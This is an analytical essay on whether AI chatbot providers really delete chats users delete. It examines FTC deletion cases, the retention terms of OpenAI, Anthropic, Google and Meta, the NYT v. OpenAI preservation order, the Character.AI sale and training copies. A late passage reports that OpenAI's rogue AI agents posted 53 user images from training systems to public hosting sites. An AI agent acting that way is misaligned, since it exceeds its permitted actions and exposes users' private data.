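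A qualified promise may still mislead users, though a company might argue otherwise. Snapchat's phrase "designed to automatically delete", for example, would be false if the servers had no instruction to delete viewed snaps. If the instruction existed but a fault stopped it from working, the phrase would still be literally true. But a user might reasonably take it to mean that the snap is gone, especially as the same page opens with "Delete is our default" and says that most messages "will be automatically deleted".

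Broad exceptions make a deletion promise harder to check than cautious verbs do. If a provider says it may keep some chats for security or legal reasons, as OpenAI does, an outsider who found an old chat could not tell whether it had been kept lawfully under an exception or by mistake. The promise is still a factual claim, but it is harder to say which surviving copies make it false, so the dispute is then about the second premise.

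Few people read privacy policies, but that is a weaker defense than it may seem for a company whose policy contains a false sentence. Users who skip the policy also miss its caveats, so the caveats cannot correct a promise those users saw in an advertisement or on a button. The FTC brought charges against Snapchat even though the company's policy included a caveat.

The objection is stronger when the false promise appears only in the policy. Even then, the FTC does not have to show that particular users read and relied on the promise, and it does bring such cases. One of its charges against Snapchat concerned a statement about location data in the company's privacy policy. That charge was settled, so it shows that the FTC is willing to make such a claim but leaves open whether a court would accept it.

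Disappearing messages were Snapchat's main attraction, whereas people use ChatGPT mostly for its answers. An AI provider could therefore offer evidence that its users would have typed the same things whatever happened to their chats. That evidence might succeed if the app's design had created only a vague impression about deletion. It would be much less convincing for someone who asked about a blood test and then pressed "Delete", since that person had shown that deletion mattered to them.

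## How false deletion claims about company servers came to light

Snapchat's critics could search phones for leftover files, but a chatbot's logs are on the provider's servers. Closer comparisons for AI providers are therefore cases in which companies allegedly kept copies on their servers after users asked for deletion.

Five cases from 2008 to 2023 involve a search engine, a social network, a dating site, a photo-storage app and a voice assistant. The first was a privacy group's complaint, and the FTC does not appear to have acted on it. The other four ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the FTC's allegations.

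### What outsiders could test

In late 2007 the search engine Ask.com introduced AskEraser, a privacy switch on its home page. According to CRN's *Ask.com Tool Protects Privacy Of Internet Users*, the company said the tool could delete a user's future searches and identifying details, such as the IP address, from its servers. It promised to do this "within hours".

EPIC, which later complained about Snapchat, examined the cookie that AskEraser placed on users' computers, a small text file that the website could read on later visits. In its *Complaint and Request for Injunction, Request for Investigation and for Other Relief* (2008), EPIC reported that the cookie recorded, to the second, when the user had switched the tool on. Two users would rarely switch it on in the same second, so the cookie worked much like an identification number, and Ask.com could have used it to track people who had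 just asked for privacy. EPIC wrote to the company in December 2007 and complained to the FTC, with several other groups, 30 days later. By the time EPIC filed a supplementary complaint in February 2008, Ask.com had changed the cookie.

EPIC could not examine the servers in the same way, so it could not check whether searches really disappeared within hours. For that part of its complaint it relied on Ask.com's own information page, where the company warned that it would sometimes keep search data "even if AskEraser appears to be turned on". EPIC objected that a court order could cause Ask.com to keep the data without the user being told. Outside firms that supplied Ask.com with news, answers and advertising also kept users' queries on their own servers.

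Ask.com replied that it had always been "open and transparent" about the tool's limits (MediaPost, *Complaint Against Ask.com Alleges Deception Regarding AskEraser*). The Center for Democracy & Technology, another privacy group, sided with the company and asked the FTC to investigate the complaint and publicly dismiss it as unfounded (Schwartz, 2008, *CDT Urges FTC to Support Privacy Enhancing Technologies*). EPIC had a reasonable argument under the FTC's deception policy, because a user who saw the switch lit up as "on" might never read the page with the exceptions. But EPIC had found only what Ask.com had already disclosed about server copies.

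By contrast, outsiders could test Facebook's servers, because each photo or video had its own web address. Any viewer could right-click on one to copy its address, and Facebook would show the file to anyone who opened that address. The FTC's *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012) alleges that these addresses still worked after users deleted or deactivated their accounts. Yet Facebook's privacy policy stated that a deleted account was "permanently deleted from Facebook". The policy added that backup copies might last for up to 90 days but would "not be available to others".

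Anyone could have checked this by copying a photo's address, deleting the account, waiting 90 days and opening the address again. The FTC did not name the person who first noticed the problem. eWeek reports that the agency investigated after EPIC complained in December 2009, partly about access to the profiles of people who had closed their accounts.

The charge was narrower than Facebook's promise. In Count 7 the FTC alleged that Facebook gave other people access to the photos, contrary to its statements, not that it still stored them. As in the imagined Snapchat case, the FTC could not have brought this count if Facebook had kept every photo but switched off the old addresses. According to a later complaint by the Department of Justice (2019), the 2012 settlement order similarly forbade Facebook to misrepresent, among other things, how far it made users' information accessible to third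 parties.

Users could repeat this test on any chatbot that gives an uploaded picture its own web address. If the picture still opened after the retention period, the provider would need to explain why. An address that no longer worked would not show whether the provider had deleted the picture, just as being unable to reopen a viewed snap did not show whether it had been deleted from Snapchat's servers.

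### What hackers published

Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, charged $19 for "Full Delete", a service marketed as completely removing a user's profile, including photographs, personal details, a record of how the person had used the site, and messages already in other members' mailboxes. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), 125,714 people in the United States paid a total of about $2.4 million for it between December 2012 and December 2015. This is unusually direct evidence for the first premise, because these users paid for deletion alone.

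The company often took a profile off the site within 48 hours but kept personal information for up to 12 months. In other cases it never removed the profile from its internal systems. It notified customers only after they had paid that it would keep "some information" for 6 to 12 months for legal and financial reasons. Every buyer could therefore learn that "Full Delete" left some data in place, but none could check whether the company deleted it within 12 months.

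It did not always do so. In August 2015 hackers calling themselves the Impact Team published data on more than 36 million customers, including people who had bought Full Delete. Some of these people had paid more than 12 months before the breach, according to *$17.5 million settlement with owner of AshleyMadison.com* (2016). The breach showed that even the notice about exceptions was inaccurate. It also did great harm to these people, because websites soon let anyone enter an email address and find out whether its owner was a member.

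The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) bars the site's owners from misrepresenting "the terms and conditions for deleting user accounts or profiles". It also requires an outside assessment of the company's data security, but not its deletion systems, every two years for 20 years. The order forbids the company from using or disclosing the information it already held on former customers, but does not require the company to erase it.

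The order included a judgment of $8.75 million and required the owners to pay $828,500 of it immediately. The FTC agreed to suspend most of the rest after reviewing the owners' finances. It obtained the money by suing directly in federal court, a method the Supreme Court barred it from using to get money in 2021.

### What emerged under investigation

About 12 million people installed Ever, a photo-storage app made by Everalbum. To leave, a user pressed "Deactivate My Account" and then confirmed by pressing "DELETE". In replies to customers, the company said that deactivation would "permanently delete all photos and videos stored on your account". But in its privacy policy, it promised only to "try to delete" information and warned about delays and backups.

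The FTC's *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc.* alleges that, until at least October 2019, the company did not delete the photos of any user who deactivated their account. About 36,000 people had deactivated their accounts since January 2017. A caveat about delays would not have made the company's deletion claims true, because it had not begun deleting any of these photos.

The FTC did not explain how it found out that Everalbum had kept photos from deactivated accounts. A former user would have seen only a closed account, whether or not the photos still existed. The agency knew that the failure affected every deactivated account and when, to the month, the company's practice changed, so it probably learned both from Everalbum itself.

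Everalbum also used customers' photos to develop face recognition. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it combined millions of faces from users' pictures with public collections to make four datasets. It left out pictures from accounts that were already deactivated when it compiled each dataset, so it did not train on the photos it was wrongly keeping at that time. But someone whose face went into the 2017 dataset and who closed the account in 2018 would not have been excluded from that dataset.

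The settlement went well beyond Snapchat's. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete two further kinds of material:

- the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without users' express consent
- any model or algorithm developed even partly from the faces or other biometric information of Ever's users.

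The FTC ordered Everalbum to destroy models mainly because the company had used face recognition without proper consent, rather than because of its false promise about deactivated accounts. Whether that remedy would work for a large AI system is a separate question.

For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If a law or court order required it to keep anything, it had to describe what it kept and why, and swear to the deletion once that duty ended. The company also had to report on its compliance after a year. The FTC promised to make that report public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. An oath gives executives a strong personal reason to check before they sign. But the order did not require an outside expert to inspect the servers, so the FTC still relied largely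 on the company's word.

### Amazon Alexa's transcripts

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is the closest of the five to a chatbot, because Amazon kept what people said to it and used their words to improve it. When an Echo speaker detects its wake word, usually "Alexa", it makes an audio file and a written transcript of the request. By default, Amazon kept both indefinitely. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that Amazon needed a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, and used the stored material to train Alexa for everyone. Children's speech was especially useful because it differs from adults' speech. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles.

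Amazon told users that they controlled their voice recordings and could delete them one at a time, all at once or automatically. Until mid-2019, however, it deleted only the audio. Without telling users, it kept the transcripts in other data stores, where it could still use them to improve the product.

The FTC alleged that Amazon's promise to delete recordings implicitly covered transcripts too. Amazon had deleted the recordings, so it could otherwise have argued that it had kept its promise. The app's design supported the FTC's reading. When a user selected "delete recording", the play button and the written text both disappeared, which suggested that Amazon had erased the transcript along with the recording.

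This extends the second premise to a copy in a different form. A transcript contains everything the person said, so a user who deleted the audio of a question about an illness would hardly be reassured that Amazon kept only the text. The argument is weaker for derived data that preserves less of the original. A label marking a conversation as harmless reveals almost nothing, though a chatbot's saved note that a user has diabetes still reveals a good deal. Because Amazon settled, no court has ruled on which kinds of derived data count as a copy.

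**Location data.** Amazon also told people who used the Alexa phone app that they could delete records of where they had been. Some of these records survived in secondary storage that users' deletion requests did not reach, and employees regularly used the data there to improve Alexa. The FTC's account of what happened next relies on Amazon's own findings:

- In February 2018 Amazon discovered the problem.
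- In October 2018 it recorded the problem as corrected.
- In April 2019 it discovered that this was wrong.
- In September 2019 it took corrective action, but found further deletion errors that same month.
- It found more errors in August and September 2020, February 2021 and early 2022.

For about six months, Amazon believed it had fixed a fault that was still there, even though it had complete access to its own servers. If an Amazon executive had sworn an oath like Everalbum's in late 2018, the statement could have been honest but false. Large companies copy data between many systems, and a deletion program reaches only the copies its developers knew about. So even a full and truthful answer from a provider may not establish whether a conversation still exists.

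The first public signs in the Amazon case came from journalists and campaigners. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that thousands of Amazon workers reviewed Alexa recordings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thirty Thousand Amazon Workers Could Access Alexa Data, FTC Says* (2023). MediaPost's *FTC Fines Amazon $25M Over Children's Voice Recordings* reports that two advocacy groups, Fairplay and the Center for Digital Democracy, complained to the FTC in May 2019 about Amazon's collection of voice data.

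Amazon received its first civil investigative demand from the FTC in about July 2019. Two months later it introduced the option to delete recordings automatically after 3 or 18 months. The FTC did not disclose who first noticed the surviving transcripts. The details about Amazon's failures to delete location data almost certainly came from the company itself, because it had never told users about them. Several of those failures occurred after the FTC's investigation had begun. The government filed its complaint in May 2023, nearly four years after the first demand.

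The FTC conceded in the complaint that users "have no way of determining" whether Amazon had fully carried out their requests, and it made this part of its legal case. Besides deception, the agency accused Amazon of unfair practices, meaning practices that cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. People can't avoid a harm they can't detect. On this theory, a provider whose deletion fails is more exposed to a charge of unfairness if users cannot check its servers.

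Amazon agreed to pay $25 million without admitting wrongdoing. The government had sought penalties only under the rules that implement the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which let parents have their child's data deleted and limit how long companies may keep it. If Amazon had kept only adults' transcripts, it would probably have owed no penalties in this first case. A chatbot provider whose users are all adults would be in the same position.

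According to the FTC, the settlement bars Amazon from using voice or location data to improve its products once a user has asked for that data to be deleted. Amazon must also notify users about the case and run a privacy program for location data. HIPAA Journal adds that Amazon must delete a child's information after the profile has been inactive for 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it.

### The routes compared

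| Route | Case | What it revealed | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test | Facebook | Photos from closed accounts still opened at their old addresses | Servers that still handed the photos out |
| The company's own notices | AskEraser; Ashley Madison | Exceptions to the advertised deletion | A company that disclosed the exceptions somewhere |
| Data breach | Ashley Madison | Records of people who had paid for deletion, some over a year earlier | A crime and weak security |
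| Press reports and campaigners' complaints | Amazon Alexa | Staff access to recordings and concerns about voice data | Enough public information to arouse suspicion |
| Compelled documents and answers | Amazon Alexa, and probably Everalbum | Failures inside the company's storage systems | An investigation and a company that had recorded the failures |
| Insider | None that the FTC identified | | Someone who knew and was willing to speak |

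The last row may be empty only because the FTC rarely explains where its information came from. Insiders do raise such problems, as Twitter's former head of security did in 2022. At Amazon, about 30,000 employees had access to Alexa recordings at one time, about half without a business need. But employees with that access do not necessarily know what remains after a deletion request.

The outside test was the only method anyone could use at any time, and it could detect only copies that a server still gave out. When a company kept a copy but stopped showing it, the truth came out through a breach or from the company's own information. The third premise therefore fails if "someone outside the company" means a user. It holds for an agency that can compel answers, such as the FTC, provided that the agency has a reason to start asking and the company knows what its systems have kept.

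The first condition matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic at present, since the FTC has reportedly sent demands to both. The agency could ask each company to list every system that stores conversations and explain how a deletion request reaches each one. Private plaintiffs can also use lawsuits to force companies to produce records, as *The New York Times* has tried to do with OpenAI. The second condition is harder to meet, as Amazon's experience with location data shows.

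### The failures nobody found

All these cases became public because something went wrong for the company. A provider that keeps data it promised to delete would not appear in the table if it never suffered a breach or attracted an investigation. An outsider who hears of no complaints about a provider therefore cannot tell whether it deletes what it promised to.

The number of cases is therefore weak evidence of how common false deletion promises are. Suppose, for simplicity, that the four settlements were the only ones of their kind. Perhaps only four companies broke their promises and the FTC caught them all, or perhaps 400 did and the FTC caught one in a hundred. Nobody has counted the companies that escaped notice, so it is impossible to tell which from the settlements alone.

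The cases are also unlikely to be typical. Ashley Madison had left passwords in plain text in emails and files, which helped intruders get in. A company that kept the same data behind better security might never have been found out, because breaches are one of the few ways outsiders have learned about server copies. Facebook's failure was easy to detect because its servers kept showing the photos. The FTC could give dates for Amazon's repeated errors because Amazon had looked for them and kept records. A company that never checked its deletion systems would have had less to hand over.

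Because of this bias, there is no basis for confidence that false deletion claims are likely to be discovered, though one good example is enough to show that they can be. A better estimate would require inspecting a sample of companies chosen without regard to suspicion, using test accounts and full access to their storage. FTC assessments do not provide such a sample because they cover only companies already under an order.

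## What AI providers promise to delete and what they keep

Without independent inspections of AI providers' servers, the fullest account of what they keep comes from the companies themselves. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had published terms that allow them to keep some copies of deleted chats. These terms matter to the second premise because keeping a copy does not make a provider's promise false if the provider clearly disclosed that it would.

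### After the user presses delete

Google says it deletes a chat with its Gemini chatbot in two steps. It aims to remove the chat from view immediately, then begins a process "designed to safely and completely delete the data from our storage systems". Google's Gemini help pages give no deadline for completing this process and refer readers to a general page on retention.

Anthropic makes the firmest commitment. Its *How long do you store my data?* says the company deletes a conversation from its "back-end storage systems" within 30 days.

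On one help page, OpenAI promises only to schedule a deleted chat for erasure within 30 days, but elsewhere on the page it describes deleted chats as "permanently deleted from OpenAI's systems within 30 days". If a user deleted a chat on 1 March, and OpenAI's software scheduled it for erasure on 31 March but crashed before erasing it, OpenAI would have kept the first promise and broken the second. The word "scheduled" would probably not protect the company, since users could reasonably read the page as a promise of erasure.

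Meta promises the least about deletion. Its AI app has a control labelled "Delete all chats and media", but the company tells users only that they will "no longer see" the chats in their history, which would be true even if Meta kept everything. Meta was more definite in 2023, when one of its product directors announced in *Privacy Matters* that typing "/reset-ai" would let people delete their AI messages (Clark, 2023). Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers AI chats but sets no fixed period for keeping them, because the company decides how long it needs information "on a case-by-case basis".

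Meta's general terms are more specific, allowing up to 90 days to delete content and up to 90 more to clear it from backups, according to the copy of the clause in ConductAtlas' *Content Deletion Retention Exceptions*. The clause does not mention AI chats. If it applies to them, a chat deleted on 1 January could last until 30 June, or longer if "technical limitations of our systems" prevented Meta from deleting it on time. A fault like the ones Amazon kept finding in Alexa's location records might count as such a limitation, which would let Meta describe a failure to delete as a permitted exception.

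The companies also differ in how long they keep chats by default. OpenAI keeps them until the user deletes them, while Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit.

### The exceptions

All four companies reserve the right to keep chats longer to meet legal duties. Their other exceptions vary, and some appear in a different document from the promise to delete. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* covers Claude's memory, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) contains most of the exceptions for Gemini.

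| What may survive | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats kept for safety or security | No fixed period | Up to 2 years if flagged; safety scores up to 7 years | No fixed period | No fixed period |
| Chats that people have reviewed | No separate period | No separate period | Up to 3 years | No separate period |
| Feedback and the chat attached to it | No separate period | 5 years | Up to 3 years | No separate period |
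| Memory made from a chat | Saved memories stay until the user deletes them | Entries stay until the user deletes them | Deleting the chat stops Gemini using it to personalise answers | The user deletes remembered details separately |
| De-identified copies | Exempt if already cut off from the account | Up to 5 years for training; possibly longer for research | The user's activity settings do not control the making of anonymised data | No separate period |

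A provider that sets fixed retention periods can look worse in this table than one that doesn't. Anthropic's seven years for a safety score is the longest period listed, but an investigator could show that Anthropic had exceeded it. To show that Meta had kept data longer than "as long as we need it," an investigator would first have to prove how long Meta needed it.

Sending feedback can make a provider keep a chat much longer. If a Gemini user turns off the Keep Activity setting, Google normally holds new chats for 72 hours, partly in case a system fails. But if the user sends feedback on an answer, Google also collects that person's chats from the last 24 hours, and it may keep the feedback and the associated chats for up to three years. Anthropic used to keep feedback for ten years but has since shortened that period.

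Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, compared with up to 30 days at OpenAI. Some business services, which are covered by separate agreements, store no conversations.

### Anthropic's change to five years

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, dated 28 August 2025, announced that the company would start keeping chats for five years if users allowed it to train models on them. Users who refused would stay on "our existing 30-day data retention period".

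The announcement does not make clear when the 30 days begin. According to Anthropic's current help page, they begin when the user deletes the conversation, so the company does not erase every chat after a month. Under an older version of its terms, Anthropic automatically deleted prompts and answers within 90 days of receiving or generating them.

The five-year period covers only new or resumed chats, so a user who allowed training and then added a message to a 2024 conversation would bring that conversation under the new period. Anthropic first set the start date at 28 September and then moved it to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. That log runs to July 2026 and lists no further change to retention.

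People disagree about how freely users made this choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described the change as a move from asking permission to assuming it. Anthropic emphasised that new users could choose when they signed up and that existing users would see a pop-up. After 8 October, existing users had to make a selection to continue using Claude.

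Anthropic also promises not to use a deleted chat to train future models. This promise covers only use, so it leaves open whether the company also erases a de-identified copy already in its training systems. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) quotes Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, as saying there is "very little transparency" about what companies remove from chats before training on them.

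### A memory that outlives its chat

When a copy of a deleted conversation survives, the provider's deletion promise may be false, misleading or narrow. A false promise is untrue as worded. A misleading promise is true as worded but leaves reasonable users believing that the copy is gone. A narrow promise is true as worded, and users understand what it leaves out. The FTC could bring a deception case over a false or misleading promise, but not over a narrow one.

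Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete the memories saved from it. Suppose a user asks about a blood test, ChatGPT saves a memory that the user has high cholesterol, and the user deletes the chat on 1 March. OpenAI should erase the chat by 31 March, but the memory has no deletion deadline. If the user deletes the memory on 1 September, OpenAI may keep a log of it until 1 October for safety and debugging. The most sensitive fact in the chat could therefore remain on OpenAI's servers for seven months after the user deleted the chat.

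OpenAI kept its promise to erase the chat in this example, so the promise is not false. The argument that it is misleading resembles the FTC's case over Alexa's transcripts, since a user may not distinguish between the chat and a note made from it.

OpenAI has a better defence than Amazon had, though, because ChatGPT users can find their saved memories in the settings and delete them. A promise that covers only the chat seems narrow if users can see the memory that survives. It looks more misleading if the summary shown to users omits a remembered detail, because a user could check the summary, find nothing about cholesterol and wrongly conclude that OpenAI no longer had that information. OpenAI's help page warns about such gaps, but the warning would be much more effective beside the "Delete" button.

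Claude's "Delete" button now does less than it used to. In the older version of memory, which some business customers still have, Claude's summary dropped the contents of a deleted conversation within 24 hours. In the 2026 version, memory entries stay after the user deletes the conversation they came from. Anthropic discloses this, but just after telling users that Claude's memory "reflects changes to your conversations as they happen". Someone who remembers the old behaviour, or who stops reading at that sentence, could easily think that deleting a conversation also removes it from memory. This is less likely to be a problem for the blood test, since Claude does not save health topics to memory unless the user turns that option on.

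These designs are choices, since a provider can make a memory depend on the chat it came from, as Anthropic did in the older version of Claude's memory. Google also tells users that deleting a chat stops Gemini from using it to personalise answers, but this promise again covers only use, not erasure.

### A reviewed chat that Google keeps for three years

Google sends a portion of Gemini chats to human reviewers, who judge the answers and suggest better ones. It disconnects the chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, but this does little to protect someone who pasted in a letter with a name, an address and a diagnosis. If a user deletes a chat that has been reviewed, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years. Users can't find out which of their chats, if any, a reviewer has read.

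The clause exists because Google stores reviewed chats separately and no longer links them to an account, according to an earlier version quoted by Gizmodo. Notebookcheck's *Google Gemini keeps reviewed chats for three years* reported in September 2026 that the clause still applied. By then it mattered more, because Google had begun replacing its older Assistant with Gemini on Android phones. Keep Activity is on by default for adults, so some people may have had their requests reviewed without deciding to try a chatbot.

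Google's strongest defence is that it states the exception plainly in its privacy notice, under a heading about how long it keeps data. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* also quotes an in-app warning that humans review some saved chats and that users should not enter anything they wouldn't want reviewed.

But users who are warned about review aren't thereby warned that the reviewed copy will survive deletion. On its help page about deleting Gemini activity, Google lists some things that remain, including public links to shared chats, but leaves out reviewed chats. It then describes a process meant to delete the data "completely". A reader could reasonably take the list to be complete, so the promise on that page is misleading, though Google could argue that the linked privacy notice corrects it.

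Anthropic's treatment of flagged chats is easier to defend. The company states the two-year exception on the same page as its 30-day promise, and few users would regard the safety score it may keep for seven years as a copy of the conversation. Even so, an automated system flags the chats, and someone whose harmless chat it flagged by mistake would have no reason to think the exception applied to them.

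The second premise therefore holds for chat logs, but a surviving copy is not enough to prove that the provider broke its promise. An investigator would also have to show that no exception covered the copy, or that users could not reasonably have been expected to know about the exception. The provider usually holds the evidence of whether an exception applied, such as a record of why it flagged a chat.

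### The court order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

Even a promise that is true when the provider makes it can fail to protect the user, because a court can order the provider to keep the data, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other news publishers brought similar cases. During discovery, when each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence from the other, the publishers learned that OpenAI was deleting some of ChatGPT's output logs. They asked the court to stop the deletions.

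The magistrate judge in charge of discovery at first turned down a request for "wholesale preservation" after a conference in January 2025, as she recalled in her order of 13 May in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025). She had asked OpenAI whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or make them anonymous. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and said that many privacy laws gave people a right to deletion.

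The publishers asked again. By May, OpenAI had still not told the judge whether it would set the data aside voluntarily, and the publishers had suggested in a letter that the number of deleted chats was significant. Wang then directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This preservation order had no end date and applied even if a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

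One concern was that the remaining chats might not be representative. For example, if people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall were more likely to delete their chats, the surviving logs would make the practice look rarer than it was. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider within days. She declined because it was too early to judge that risk or whether the order was proportionate, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

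OpenAI put its side to users in OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), published on 5 June. It called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and argued that the publishers were only speculating that deleted chats would help them. It had also appealed to the district judge. The order covered people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and most business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover:

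- ChatGPT Enterprise, which the judge excluded on 27 May
- ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities
- business customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI never stored their conversations.

On 9 October 2025 the court approved an agreement between the two sides that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving data from certain accounts. According to Willison (2025) in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, the *Times* had flagged these accounts.

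In a separate dispute over which chats the publishers could read, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case. She declined to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, so it did not include chats started after the preservation order.

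### A chat deleted on 1 June 2025

Suppose a Plus subscriber in Chicago started a chat on 1 June 2025 and deleted it the same day. The chat disappeared from the sidebar at once, and OpenAI's normal policy was to delete it from its systems by 1 July. Because of the order, OpenAI instead had to move it to a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open.

The autumn agreement ended OpenAI's duty to set aside more chats, but OpenAI had already set aside this user's chat. On 22 October OpenAI confirmed that it was still holding user data from April to September 2025. By then the chat was 113 days past its deletion deadline, and OpenAI gave no date for erasing it.

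The result would have been different for other people who deleted a chat on the same day. OpenAI would have preserved a Berlin subscriber's chat over the summer, but no longer had to keep it after the October agreement. It would have deleted an Enterprise customer's chat on the usual schedule. None of the three could have told from the app whether OpenAI had kept the chat, since it disappeared the same way for all of them.

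Whether a deleted chat was preserved also depended on when it was deleted. A chat deleted on 1 April should have been gone by 1 May, before the order of 13 May, but one deleted on 20 April might still have been waiting for erasure when the order came. This probably explains why OpenAI's preserved data starts in April.

OpenAI's promise to the user in Chicago was literally true, because its policy allowed it to keep deleted chats if the law required. OpenAI also could not lawfully have ignored the order. But the user pressed "Delete" 19 days after the order and four days before OpenAI published its explanation. Someone relying on the company's usual description of deletion had no reason to think that a general exception for legal duties by then applied to almost every consumer account.

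The public reaction suggests that many people had not expected this. VentureBeat quoted a user who asked, in a post with more than a million views, whether "my deleted chatgpt chats are actually not deleted". Angry posts are weaker evidence than a survey, but they are the kind of evidence that would lead the FTC to commission one. EPIC had warned of the same problem with AskEraser in 2008.

The promise was therefore misleading for a few weeks because of what OpenAI omitted. A notice beside the "Delete" button, starting in mid-May, would have largely solved the problem. The notice at the top of OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload?* was much vaguer. It warned that "recent legal developments" might affect retention for "certain services" and referred readers to the company's blog.

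### What the lawsuit revealed about deletion

The case suggested that OpenAI was in fact deleting chats. In her order, Wang referred to the logs as data "that OpenAI has been destroying". The publishers had good lawyers and a strong interest in finding surviving copies, yet they argued that the chats were disappearing. If OpenAI had secretly kept the chats, it could easily have answered that complaint. This is better evidence than a help page, because a company that misleads a court risks serious penalties. But it is weaker than an inspection of OpenAI's servers would be, and it doesn't cover memories, backups or de-identified copies.

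OpenAI told the court that it retained "many, many billions" of conversations, but that a "fraction" of those from Free, Plus and Pro accounts had not been retained. It did not say in its filing how large that fraction was.

Finally, the order showed that OpenAI can interrupt its deletion process. It was able to move chats awaiting deletion into a separate store for only some kinds of account, while the app looked the same to users. A provider could do the same without a court order.

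Private lawsuits therefore give some support to the third premise, because a judge can make a provider answer questions about its logs. But the publishers were looking for copies of their articles, and the public learned about deletion only incidentally. A user who wanted to know about one chat would have to file their own lawsuit, and would need some evidence of a broken promise to make much progress.

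### When the company itself is for sale

When an AI provider goes bankrupt, its stored chats can pass to a company that never made the original promise to delete them. Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that it had about 12 million monthly users, at least 2 million of them children, who spent around two hours a day on the service. Its chief executive partly blamed legal costs; families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots contributed to their children's suicides and self-harm.

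Character.AI's chats had a commercial value separate from its software. Disney offered $20 million to license some of the company's technology, but the offer excluded users' data and conversations, so another buyer could acquire them. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to such a sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

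In early December a bidder won the platform at auction for more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the service would keep running and user data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. A court still had to approve the sale.

Other providers' chats could pass to a new owner in a similar way. Meta tells users in its privacy policy that if it sells part of its business, it will in some cases give their information to the new owner, as far as the law allows.

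When an AI provider is sold, the buyer gets access to its servers and could find conversations that the provider had claimed to delete. The buyer would be one of the few outsiders able to check the promise, but it would have just paid for the data and might prefer to say nothing.

People who deleted their Character.AI chats before the auction have to hope that the company had really erased them. Leaving the chats of users under 18 out of the sale does not delete those chats, and the families suing the company may need some of them as evidence.

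## What deletion means once a conversation has been used for training

Erasing a chat log may not be enough if the company has already trained a model on the conversation. The training set may contain a second copy, and the model may have learned to reproduce some of the text. The company can erase the second copy if it can find it. Removing the chat from the model's weights is harder because they are billions of numbers, and no particular group of them is the chat. The problem affects many people, since most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, as Barrett (2026) notes in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*.

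### From the chat log to the training set

A ChatGPT user who has never changed the training setting might upload a photo of blood-test results and ask what they mean. OpenAI stores the conversation in its chat log. If OpenAI selects the conversation for training, it makes a copy without the account details, then uses a program called Privacy Filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. The cleaned copy can then go to the systems that train and test models.

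On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its rogue agents had leaked 53 user images from its internal training and testing systems, which shows that such copies exist outside the product. The agents posted the images on image-hosting sites at unlisted links. All the images came from users who had not opted out of training, as Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. OpenAI has had most of the images taken down.

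This is good evidence, because the company had no reason to invent something so embarrassing, but it does not show that any of these users had deleted their chats. OpenAI also declined to say when the agents posted the images or whether the images showed real people, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

OpenAI said it could not link the images back to user accounts. That protects users if the data leaks, but it also means OpenAI cannot find the training copy when a user presses "Delete". If the blood-test user deleted the chat a month after OpenAI had copied it, the company would know which log to erase but not which training file. It could still search for the picture if the user sent it in again, or erase every training file from that month, but pressing "Delete" does not trigger either.

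Anthropic can keep its promise not to train future models on deleted chats only if it can still recognise those chats when the next round of training begins. To do that, it must either keep some link between the chats and the account until then or match chats by their content.

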